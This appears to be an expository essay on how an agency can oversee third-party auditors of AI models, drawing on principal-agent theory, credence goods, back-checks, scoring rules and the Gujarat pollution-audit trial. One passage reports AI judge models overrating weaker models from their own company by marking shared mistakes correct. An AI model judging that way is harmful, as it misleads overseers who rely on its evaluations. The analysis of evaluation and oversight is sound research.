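The agency also does not know how good the auditor is. Crawford and Sobel's expert may have perfect information, whereas *The Economics of Advice* (2011) allows for an adviser with only a noisy signal. Suppose that one inspection in ten produces a number unrelated to the truth, perhaps because the model had seen the test questions in training, and that neither side can tell which one. With a bias of 0.05, the loss from a binding finding rises from 0.0025 to about 0.019. The failed inspections add nearly seven times as much loss as the bias does. If just under half of inspections failed in this way, the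 agency would do better to ignore the auditor.

The model is a poor guide to whether a particular agency should delegate, because nobody can measure *b* for an AI evaluator and much of the evaluator's skill is also unknown. It is more useful as a warning that a fixed arrangement can become a bad one as the auditor's goals drift from the agency's.

### Formal and real authority

Most agencies will formally keep the final decision, but that may make little difference in practice. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A principal who hasn't worked out the answer will approve what a better-informed agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. Deimen and Szalay describe a case in which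 the informed party gets its way whoever holds formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole's formula for the principal's payoff shows how losing staff affects an agency. Suppose the best decision is worth 100 to the agency. It works out that decision itself with probability *E*. Otherwise it relies on the auditor, which has an answer with probability *e*, and the auditor's preferred answer is worth on average a share α of the full value. Leaving aside what the agency spends on its own research, its expected payoff is

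100 × [*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α].

Let *e* be 0.9 and α be 0.8. If the agency can work out the answer 30% of the time (*E* = 30%), its payoff is about 80. If it loses most of its specialists and *E* falls to 5%, the payoff falls to 73, which might seem acceptable given the savings on salaries. But if the auditor's goals later move away from the agency's and α drops to 0.4, the payoff is 39, whereas with its specialists the agency would still have had 55. The staff cuts therefore reduce the payoff by 7 when the two sides mostly agree and by 16 after they have diverged. Without any change in the law, the cuts also raise the share of decisions that the auditor in effect makes from 63% to about 86%.

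An auditor with real authority may also have a reason to keep the agency ignorant. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent can share information that makes the principal's own research easier. If the principal has the final say, the agent gains from sharing only if the principal's choice would give it a fraction of what it wants that exceeds its own chance of finding an answer and getting it approved. That chance rises as the agent becomes more expert, so the agent has less reason to share. An evaluator in this position might deliver every report on time but never share the tools it used or explain how it chose its tests.

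Closer checking by the agency doesn't always help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent looks for good projects that nobody has identified yet, and it puts in less effort if it expects the principal to overrule it. They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking makes the agent behave better. An AI inspection involves both kinds of work. Checking whether the evaluator ran the 40 tests in its contract is ordinary monitoring. But searching for a danger that nobody has thought of takes initiative, and the evaluator may produce fewer leads if the agency second-guesses each one.

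One compromise is to let the auditor's finding take effect but allow the agency to reverse it later, at some loss to itself. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the principal uses this power only when the stakes are high, so the agent keeps some initiative. An agency could do something like this while a model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it, but not after the developer has published the weights and others have copied them.

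### Work the buyer can't judge afterwards

Buyers can judge some goods, such as a chair, by inspecting them before purchase, and others, such as a restaurant meal, by using them. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them, or only at great expense. Someone whose mechanic replaces a gearbox knows that the car now runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

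An AI audit is an extreme credence good. After a car repair, the owner at least finds out whether the car runs. But if an agency approves a model and nothing terrible happens in the following year, the audit may have been excellent, the model may have been safe whatever the auditor did, or the model may be dangerous in a way no one has exploited yet.

In a 2006 review of the theory of credence goods, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer distinguished several ways an expert can cheat a customer: doing less than the customer needs, doing more, or charging for work the expert didn't do. For an AI evaluator, these would be a shallow inspection, unnecessary tests, and a bill for expert hours when a junior employee or a script did the work.

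The theory offers a remedy when customers can verify which service they received. Suppose a shallow inspection costs the auditor £100,000 and a deep one £200,000. With a fixed fee of £250,000, the auditor makes a profit of £150,000 on a shallow inspection and £50,000 on a deep one. If the agency instead pays £150,000 for a shallow inspection and £250,000 for a deep one, the auditor makes £50,000 on either and has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one.

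That pricing works only to the extent that the agency can tell a thorough inspection from a shallow one. A non-specialist can confirm from logs that testers spent 600 hours on a model and sent it 50,000 prompts, but can't judge from them whether better testers would have tried something else. An evaluator could therefore do a lot of shallow testing and charge the higher price.

The management scholar Anurag Sharma made a related argument about doctors, lawyers and other professionals in *Professional as Agent* (1997). In the usual principal-agent model, the problem is that the principal can't see what the agent does. A professional's client may see everything and still not understand it, as a patient might watch a video of their own operation without learning whether the surgeon did it well. Sharma thought other things restrain professionals, including their own sense of duty, the judgement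 of their peers, their employer's rules and the client's part in the work.

Peers are probably the most promising restraint on AI auditors, because they can assess work that the agency can't. But peer review in medicine can draw on licensing boards and many doctors who don't work with the one under review. AI auditing is a field of a few hundred people, so a reviewer may well be the auditor's former colleague, a competitor, or someone hoping to work for the auditor.

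### Unwilling or unable

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that the auditor's report didn't mention. The auditor may have found it and kept quiet, or may have looked hard and missed it. Economists call this an identification problem, because the report reads the same in both cases and the available evidence can't show which happened.

DeAngelo defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers and reports a fault, so two auditors can have the same quality for different reasons. If one discovers 90% of serious faults and reports 40% of those it discovers, and another discovers 40% and reports 90% of those, both report 36% of all serious faults to the agency. The agency usually can't calculate that figure, because it doesn't know how many faults there were.

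The agency needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If new rules on fees and appointments made the first auditor report 90% of what it discovers, it would report 81% of all serious faults. The same rules would help the second auditor little, because even if it reported everything it discovered, its share would rise only from 36% to 40%. That auditor needs better tools, better staff or deeper access.

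Motive and skill can also affect each other. An evaluator that doesn't want to find problems may decline to hire the specialist who would find them, and a few years later it may be unable to find them even if it tries. Its staff could then truthfully say that they reported everything they found. Lack of skill can also change motive. An evaluator that keeps missing problems may come to depend on the developer's engineers for explanations and gradually adopt their view of what matters.

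Aghion and Tirole assume away part of this problem. In their model, some projects are bad enough that an agent who has learned nothing would rather admit it than recommend one at random. In auditing, ignorance is much easier to hide. An auditor can truthfully report "We found no evidence of dangerous capability" whether it searched thoroughly or didn't know how to search.

A principal can learn something about an agent by watching what it does with power. Gautier and Paolini (2000), in *Delegation and Information Revelation*, show that an agent's delegated decisions can completely reveal its information to the principal. *Transferable Control* examines cases where a principal can give an agent control but can't commit to doing so, and notes that giving the agent control lets the principal learn about its ability or loyalty. An agency could try this by letting a new evaluator decide a few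 low-stakes cases. But the agency could infer the evaluator's information from those decisions only if it already knew what the evaluator wanted, and a lenient decision could again come from poor skill or from a wish to please. An evaluator that planned to favour a developer might also behave well until the stakes were high enough.

Separating the two explanations requires varying one factor while holding the other constant, for instance by changing how an auditor is paid without changing its staff, or by checking its work on a known fault.

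### The developer as a future employer

The skills that make a good AI auditor are much the same as those developers want in their own safety and security teams. Someone who can uncover a model's hidden ability can also help remove it before release. The people best able to find faults in a model are therefore often the ones its developer would most like to hire, and developers can usually pay far more than a nonprofit or a government.

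Aghion and Tirole count career prospects among the private benefits that can make an agent's recommendations differ from what the principal wants. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, even without a job offer. The tester might choose the gentler of two defensible wordings, or decide that spending a third week on a suspicious result isn't worth annoying the developer.

But the hope of being hired by a developer can also make testers work harder. In 1995 the economist Yeon-Koo Che showed that regulators may invest more in expertise if they expect the industry to reward it later, and that a government might therefore tolerate some movement of staff between regulators and industry. Breaking a safeguard that a developer thought was sound may be the best way for a young researcher to get hired. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who does the developer's hiring.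 A head of security might want the person who exposed the flaw, while an executive trying to meet a launch date might not.

Career hopes may also affect what testers look for. A clever new attack impresses an employer more than a careful repeat of last year's tests, so a tester who is thinking about their next job could be tough on the developer and still neglect what the agency asked for.

Departures reduce what the auditor knows, even if nobody softens a finding. Suppose an evaluator loses a quarter of its staff each year and immediately replaces them with beginners. After a few years, about 56% of its staff will have been there for at least two years. At an agency that loses 40% a year, only 36% will. If some agency staff leave for the evaluator, and some evaluator staff leave for developers, each organisation is training staff for the one it is supposed to check.

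Barring auditors from joining a company they inspected until, say, two years after they leave the job would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make auditing a worse career for the people with the best outside offers, some of whom would go straight to a developer instead. An agency could compensate them with higher salaries. If it can't, it has to choose between auditors who might be hoping for a job with a developer and auditors whom developers wouldn't want.

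## Checks an oversight body can run without matching the auditor's knowledge

Repeating part of an inspection usually takes less expertise than designing one, and comparing two auditors' reports takes even less. An oversight body can therefore partly check the work of an auditor even when it couldn't do that work itself. These checks may catch an auditor that hides its findings or one that lacks the skill to find problems, but the oversight body often can't tell which.

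### Repeating part of the audit

In a back-check, someone other than the auditor repeats part of an audit to check the result, as researchers arranged for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For an AI model, the auditor would hand over its test scripts, settings and logs, and the developer would keep the tested version available. An engineer could then rerun twenty of the tests, even without the knowledge needed to devise them. The oversight body should choose which tests to rerun only after the auditor has reported, because an auditor who knew the selection in advance could take care with those tests and neglect the rest.

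An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly if

chance of a check × chance that the check exposes a false report × penalty ≥ gain from a false report.

Suppose a false report is worth £1 million to the auditor. If the oversight body checks 20% of reports and detects half of the false ones it checks, a false report has a 10% chance of being detected, so the penalty must be at least £10 million to deter the auditor. If the body detects only a tenth of the false reports it checks, the chance falls to 2% and the penalty must be at least £50 million.

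Many AI evaluators couldn't pay either fine. An evaluator with £2 million can't lose more than that to a fine, so deterring it from filing a false report would take at least a 50% chance of exposure. If checks expose half of false reports, the oversight body would have to check every report, and if they expose only a tenth, even that wouldn't be enough. Revoking the evaluator's licence adds to the penalty, but only by what the licence is worth to it. It may be easier to reduce the gain from a false report, for instance by not letting the developer choose the evaluator.

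The chance of exposure also depends on how much the auditor falsified. If it altered five results out of 100 and the back-checker reruns 20 at random, the back-checker has about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the auditor altered only the one result that would have delayed a release, the chance is 20%. So it makes sense to rerun every result the decision depends on and sample the others.

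Large penalties also fall on honest auditors. AI models don't always give the same answer twice, so a back-check might wrongly contradict, say, 2% of the honest reports it covers. If 20% of reports are checked and the penalty is £10 million, this costs an honest auditor an average of £40,000 per report, which it would presumably add to its fee.

The condition above deals with lying. An auditor that skims the work and reports whatever seems likely needs a different incentive. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this using the example of students who grade each other's essays while teaching assistants regrade a few. A student will read carefully if

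chance of a check × (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for skimming) ≥ cost of care,

where both rewards are what the student would expect if a check took place.

A careful inspection of an AI system might cost the auditor £100,000 more than a shallow one, and the oversight body might pay a £400,000 bonus when a back-check agrees with the report. If back-checks agree with careful reports 90% of the time and shallow ones 40%, care raises the auditor's expected bonus by £200,000 when a report is checked. The oversight body then has to check at least half of all reports for the bonus to cover the extra cost of care.

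Paying an auditor for agreeing with the back-check works badly when serious faults are rare. If 95% of systems have none, an auditor can report "no serious fault" every time and agree with the back-check in 95% of cases. A careful auditor that agrees 97% of the time would be paid £8,000 more for £100,000 of extra work. Gao and colleagues use a reward that removes the advantage of giving the same answer every time. The auditor gets a point if its report on an item matches the trusted report on that item, and loses a point if its report on a second item matches the trusted report on an unrelated third item. An auditor that always gives the same answer then earns nothing on average.

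However, when one system in twenty has a fault, a perfect auditor would earn an average of only 0.095 points per check. If the oversight body checks 20% of reports, each point must be worth about £5.3 million to repay the extra work. The auditor would receive that bonus in only about one of every 53 inspections, so a small evaluator could hardly rely on it to cover its costs.

An oversight body can rerun the auditor's scripts to expose invented or altered results. This mostly detects an auditor's unwillingness to report what it found. It doesn't detect an inability to test the system properly, because the rerun repeats any flaw in the test. It also won't reveal a danger that the auditor never looked for. Someone has to inspect the system afresh to find such a danger.

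### Hiring a second auditor

The value of a second auditor depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that auditors A and B miss a given fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The probability that both miss it is

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB)).

If two auditors each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both, so the second auditor catches 80% of what the first missed. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, 12% get past both, and the second auditor catches only 40% of what the first missed.

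Adding more auditors doesn't help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling in which *n* auditors with pairwise correlation ρ are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five auditors are worth 1.67 and nine are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than two.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI auditors, but researchers have measured it for AI models that judge text, which matters if auditors use such models to read transcripts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation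 of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Variation in item difficulty accounted for only 7% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models', and by the same formula the annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on this dataset.

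The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones may not be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. When one model judged another's answers, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models. An auditor that uses an AI judge from the developer it is inspecting therefore risks overrating the developer's model.

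Ghanem and Al-Bander extend this worry to everything an auditing system shares with the system it inspects, including the underlying model, the software tools and the safety filters. In their model, a shared component sometimes causes every auditor that uses it to miss the same fault, and hiring more of those auditors can't reduce the overall miss rate below the rate of these shared misses. They assume that each auditor misses 10% of faults and use a correlation of 0.44, based on Kohli's panel. They calculate that three auditors together would miss 4.65% of faults and nine would miss 4.64%, while two independent auditors would miss 1%.

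That floor is only an upper bound, because the same correlation could arise without a shared component if some faults are hard for every auditor. In that case, three auditors would miss 3.20% of faults and nine would miss 0.94%. The two explanations give identical results for pairs of auditors, so telling them apart would require at least three auditors and a set of known faults, such as planted ones.

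An oversight body can ask which AI models and tools its auditor uses without settling this. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the system under inspection, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 overall if it ran the developer's own model on the developer's self-reported logs. An auditor that won't disclose its components can get at most 1 on what it shares with the system. The questions are useful, but the paper's estimates of how many faults each arrangement would catch follow from assumed values, so they aren't evidence about real audits.

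Two auditors that both hope for more work from the same developer may stay quiet about the same problem, even if their methods differ. A second auditor that uses different methods therefore helps find problems the first was unable to detect. It helps bring out problems the first was unwilling to report if it doesn't rely on the same developer for income.

The overlap between two reports also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose auditor A finds 20 faults, auditor B finds 15, and 10 appear in both reports. B then found half of A's faults. If their findings are independent, B probably found about half of all the faults, so there are about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If the auditors tend to miss the same faults, the true number is higher.

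When two auditors disagree, the oversight body may not know whom to believe. Hard evidence, such as a transcript that others can reproduce, can settle the matter. Without it, the body might act whenever either auditor raises an alarm, but this increases false alarms. If each auditor raises a false alarm in 5% of inspections, independently of the other, at least one will raise a false alarm in almost 10%.

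### Judging auditors by what happens later

An oversight body could renew an auditor's licence only if the systems the auditor approved turn out to be safe, without examining the auditor's methods. This takes little technical knowledge, but serious incidents are too rare for it to work well. A system with a 1% yearly risk of a serious incident has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a system with a 3% yearly risk still has a 74% chance. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would, after ten years without a serious incident, put the probability of the lower one at only 55%.

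The evidence would favour the lower risk by 20 to 1 only after about 147 clean years. An oversight body could reach that ratio in ten years by pooling the records of fifteen similar systems, but the auditor's staff, its tests and the systems would all have changed by then. Lesser incidents offer more evidence. If they occur with a yearly probability of 10% under a good auditor and 30% under a bad one, about twelve clean years would give the same ratio. But an auditor that is good at preventing minor incidents may still miss the danger of a major one.

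An incident doesn't show whether the auditor was unwilling, unable or unlucky. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a similar problem with lenders that use algorithms to decide who gets credit. A wave of defaults may come from reckless lending or from a recession. If the regulator punishes every bad outcome, even a well-meaning lender may turn away all risky applicants, including people who would have repaid.

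An AI auditor that could lose its licence over incidents involving systems it approved would have a reason to reject too many systems. The oversight body might never find out, because unreleased systems have no safety record. Blattner and colleagues suggest both checking a system before it goes into use and imposing fines for bad results afterwards.

### Scoring stated probabilities

An oversight body can learn more from outcomes if the auditor gives probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not. It can score a forecast that outsiders have a 10% chance of breaking a safeguard within three months, but no outcome could prove a report wrong for calling the risk "moderate".

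The best-known score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast that outsiders will break the safeguard scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if they do and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if they don't.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, is proper, and lower scores are better. If the auditor thinks an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 10% to please the developer, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between what it believes and what it reports.

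The average penalty grows with the square of the distortion, so small distortions cost the auditor very little. If the oversight body deducts £1 million for each full point, shading 30% down to 10% costs the auditor £40,000 on average, but shading it to 25% costs only £2,500. A developer's goodwill could easily be worth more than that. The oversight body can look for persistent shading across many forecasts. If an auditor gives 10% to each of thirty unrelated events and those forecasts are right, the chance that nine or more happen is about 0.2%. If the real chance of each event is 30%, nine should happen on average.

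Dishonest auditors and auditors with bad judgement can both score poorly, so the method can catch either kind but can't tell them apart. It can also penalise valuable warnings. If an auditor warns that outsiders have an 80% chance of breaking a safeguard, the developer may fix it, in which case the break-in never happens and the auditor gets a bad score of 0.64. To avoid this, the oversight body could ask for forecasts about something the warning won't change, such as whether a second team with ten days' access can make the original, unfixed model complete a particular task.

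### Comparing reports when no outcome appears

An oversight body can never observe the correct answer to some audit questions. For example, if a report says that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the body should not check the claim by waiting for an amateur to try. Peer prediction methods are meant for such cases. They reward each reviewer according to how its report compares with other reviewers' reports.

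The simplest version pays two reviewers if they agree. Some versions pay more for agreeing on an unusual answer, so that reviewers can't do well just by giving the most common one. Others also ask reviewers to predict what their colleagues will report, and score those predictions with a proper scoring rule. In all of them, a reviewer who expects the others to be careful and honest should gain by being careful and honest too.

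Gao and colleagues argue that information all evaluators can get with little effort undermines this check. Students grading an essay could all base their grades on its length. AI evaluators could all repeat the risk rating the developer has already published.

Suppose two evaluators rate a model's risk on a five-point scale and get £200,000 each if their ratings match. Careful testing costs each evaluator £100,000, and two careful evaluators agree 85% of the time, so each makes £70,000 on average. If only one is careful and the other copies the developer's published rating, their ratings match just 30% of the time and the copier makes £60,000 on average, which is less than it would make by testing carefully. But if both copy the developer, they always agree and make £200,000 each with no work. They can do this without discussing it, because the published rating is the obvious one to copy.

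Gao and colleagues prove that no method can always prevent this problem if it relies only on the reviewers' reports and doesn't assume prior knowledge of how their information is distributed. For every such method, there are situations in which all the reviewers would do better by reporting the information that takes little effort to get. In several of the experiments they cite, people reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

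According to the paper, an oversight body that can get a few trusted inspections does better to use them without peer comparison than to combine them with peer prediction. It pays auditors a flat fee and rewards or penalises them only when a trusted inspector has examined the same system. For the peer-prediction methods studied in the paper, under some general conditions, this needs no more trusted inspections than the combined approach. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because each auditor does best by working carefully whatever the others do.

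That result assumes rewards are free for the organiser, as grades are, so it might not hold where the oversight body pays cash. It also assumes the trusted inspector is unbiased. A government institute could fill that role for AI, but if its aims have drifted too, auditors will learn to match its bias. With those caveats, an oversight body that can afford twenty trusted inspections should probably use them as back-checks before it tries anything more elaborate.

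### Auditing with a simple summary

The checks so far help an oversight body judge its auditor. A body with only a limited ability to understand AI systems also has to decide whether to allow complex systems and audit them, or restrict developers to systems simple enough for it to understand.

Blattner and colleagues model this choice for a regulator and a lender. The lender can build a credit-scoring model from hundreds of variables, but the regulator can understand only a summary of how the model treats a few of them. Under the first policy, the regulator restricts the lender beforehand to a model simple enough for the regulator to understand in full. Under the second, the lender may build any model and the regulator then requires the summary to look a certain way, but the lender remains free to choose whatever the summary leaves out.

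According to the 2021 draft of the paper, the regulator should impose no restriction beforehand if the bias from the two sides' different goals is small relative to uncertainty about the conditions in which the model will operate. A simple model removes the bias but also stops a well-informed lender from adapting to those conditions.

Under the 2023 revision's more exact test, auditing afterwards is better for the regulator than requiring a simple model if the summary leaves less unexplained in the difference between the two sides' preferred models than in the regulator's own preferred model. Suppose that simplifying the regulator's preferred model would lose 30 units of accuracy, and that the two sides' models differ by 40 units. If the summary captures 30 of those 40 units, the lender can exploit the other 10, so auditing is better. If the summary captures only 5, the lender can exploit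 35, and the regulator would do better with the simple model.

Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should choose the variables for the summary that best predict where the regulator and the lender disagree. The usual approach is to choose those that best describe how the model behaves on average. For example, a lender may treat a home-equity loan as a good sign, while a regulator worried about a recession treats it as a bad one. A summary of how the model handles past defaults could describe its typical behaviour well and still miss this disagreement.

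The idea was tested on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables, using summaries of five variables. In one test, the regulator wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants.

| What the lender may use | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, without an audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| A simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
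| A simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| A complex model, audited with a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| A complex model, audited with a targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

With either kind of summary, the audited complex models had a smaller approval gap and predicted repayment better than the simple ones. The targeted summary almost eliminated the gap and added very little error.

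This is decent evidence for credit scoring, where the regulator knew exactly what it disagreed with the lender about, but much weaker evidence for frontier AI. Five variables can't summarise a system that writes code and uses other software, and the regulator may not know in advance what the developer will want to hide. The size of the possible harm also matters, since a lender can correct a bad credit model after some costly mistakes, but a developer can't withdraw published weights. The audit therefore has to happen before the weights are published, and restricting the model beforehand may be worth a considerable loss of performance.

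The advice about targeted summaries could still help an oversight body supervise its auditor. Hours worked, tests completed and topics covered describe an audit only in general terms, much as the usual summary describes a credit model. If the oversight body suspects its auditor of trying to please developers, it would learn more from the changes made between the draft the developer saw and the final report. If it suspects the auditor of pursuing its own research, it could ask what share of the auditor's time was spent on tests the oversight body ordered. It would have to revise these questions periodically, because the auditor's aims may drift and the two may come to disagree about something else.

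## Field and laboratory experiments on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked

The models and calculations so far assume that auditors behave differently when the rules for appointing, paying and checking them change. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly in pollution control and accounting. The most informative experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed the rules for about half of a group of industrial plants and arranged independent measurements of the pollution.

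### Gujarat's auditors under the old rules

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

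*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's safeguards, which were sensible on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

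In practice, plants shopped around. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Three proper visits to a typical textile plant, with laboratory analysis, would have cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

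This is discouraging for schemes that let AI developers choose among licensed auditors. California's scheme will allow this, although the state bans payments that depend on the audit's result.

### The new rules

The researchers provisionally listed 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put half of those in each region under new rules. After they removed plants that turned out to be exempt from audits, 473 remained, with 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old. Most were textile factories. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

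Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

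The money in the pool came from research funds, so the experiment didn't test a levy on the inspected companies, which is probably how a permanent scheme would raise the money.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report.

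### Honest reports and cleaner plants

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
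| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row contains the main result. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but didn't end them.

The back-checks ruled out two explanations other than fraud for the cluster of readings just under the limit. Plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or officials might have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the back-check readings would also have clustered there, but they did not.

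The experiment also helps distinguish unwilling auditors from unable ones. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2009, as did 15 of 34 in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The firms could evidently produce less flattering reports when they had a reason to. However, the new fee also covered the cost of proper sampling, which the old price did not, so some of the improvement may have come from the higher pay.

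Plants under the new rules then polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives this as a 28% reduction. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

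Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate audits changed the plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI developer would likewise have little reason to respond to an honest audit if the oversight body usually ignored the findings.

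### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fixed fee and the back-checks. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to fail without the others. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could invent them and still collect the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win work even with back-checks.

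The bonuses for accuracy started a year after the other new rules, so there is some separate evidence on their effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses made reports more accurate, but it isn't experimental evidence, since something else might have changed for those plants at the same time.

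Auditors already reported higher readings in the first year, when the researchers had announced no penalty for inaccuracy. They may have feared losing their place in a scheme that paid well, which would have deterred inaccurate reporting much as a fine would.

The experiment lasted only two years, so it provides little evidence about drift. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if back-checkers started colluding with auditors.

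### The back-checks that never came

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and didn't introduce the reform until early 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the auditors' work would also be double-checked for accuracy.

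As of 2019, however, the regulator hadn't introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials reviewed the auditors' reports themselves. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. A former official said the regulator had adopted only a few of the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

Gujarat kept the parts that software could run and left out the part that required factory visits. Without those visits, the regulator has no good way to notice if auditors go back to inventing readings. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how common false readings have been since 2015, so the 80% reduction applies to the full package, not to the version the state adopted.

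Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but made no changes. India's national government issued audit rules in August 2025 that provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Random auditors, but not random inspections

Choosing auditors at random removes the plant's influence over who inspects it. The same researchers found that a different policy, randomly choosing which plants to inspect, leaves some of the inspectors' knowledge unused.

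In a second experiment, run alongside the audit trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the regulator's own inspections at one group of plants. The extra visits went to plants at random, and compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier draft, they reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, so the programme looked successful by the usual measures of activity. But they also reported that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit.

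When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it suspected most might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of the regulator's choices. In the model's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment didn't measure this difference directly, so the estimate depends on the model being right.

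The inspectors' knowledge presumably came from sources such as past visits and complaints, which are hard to write into a rule about how often to inspect. Their knowledge was still far from complete, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

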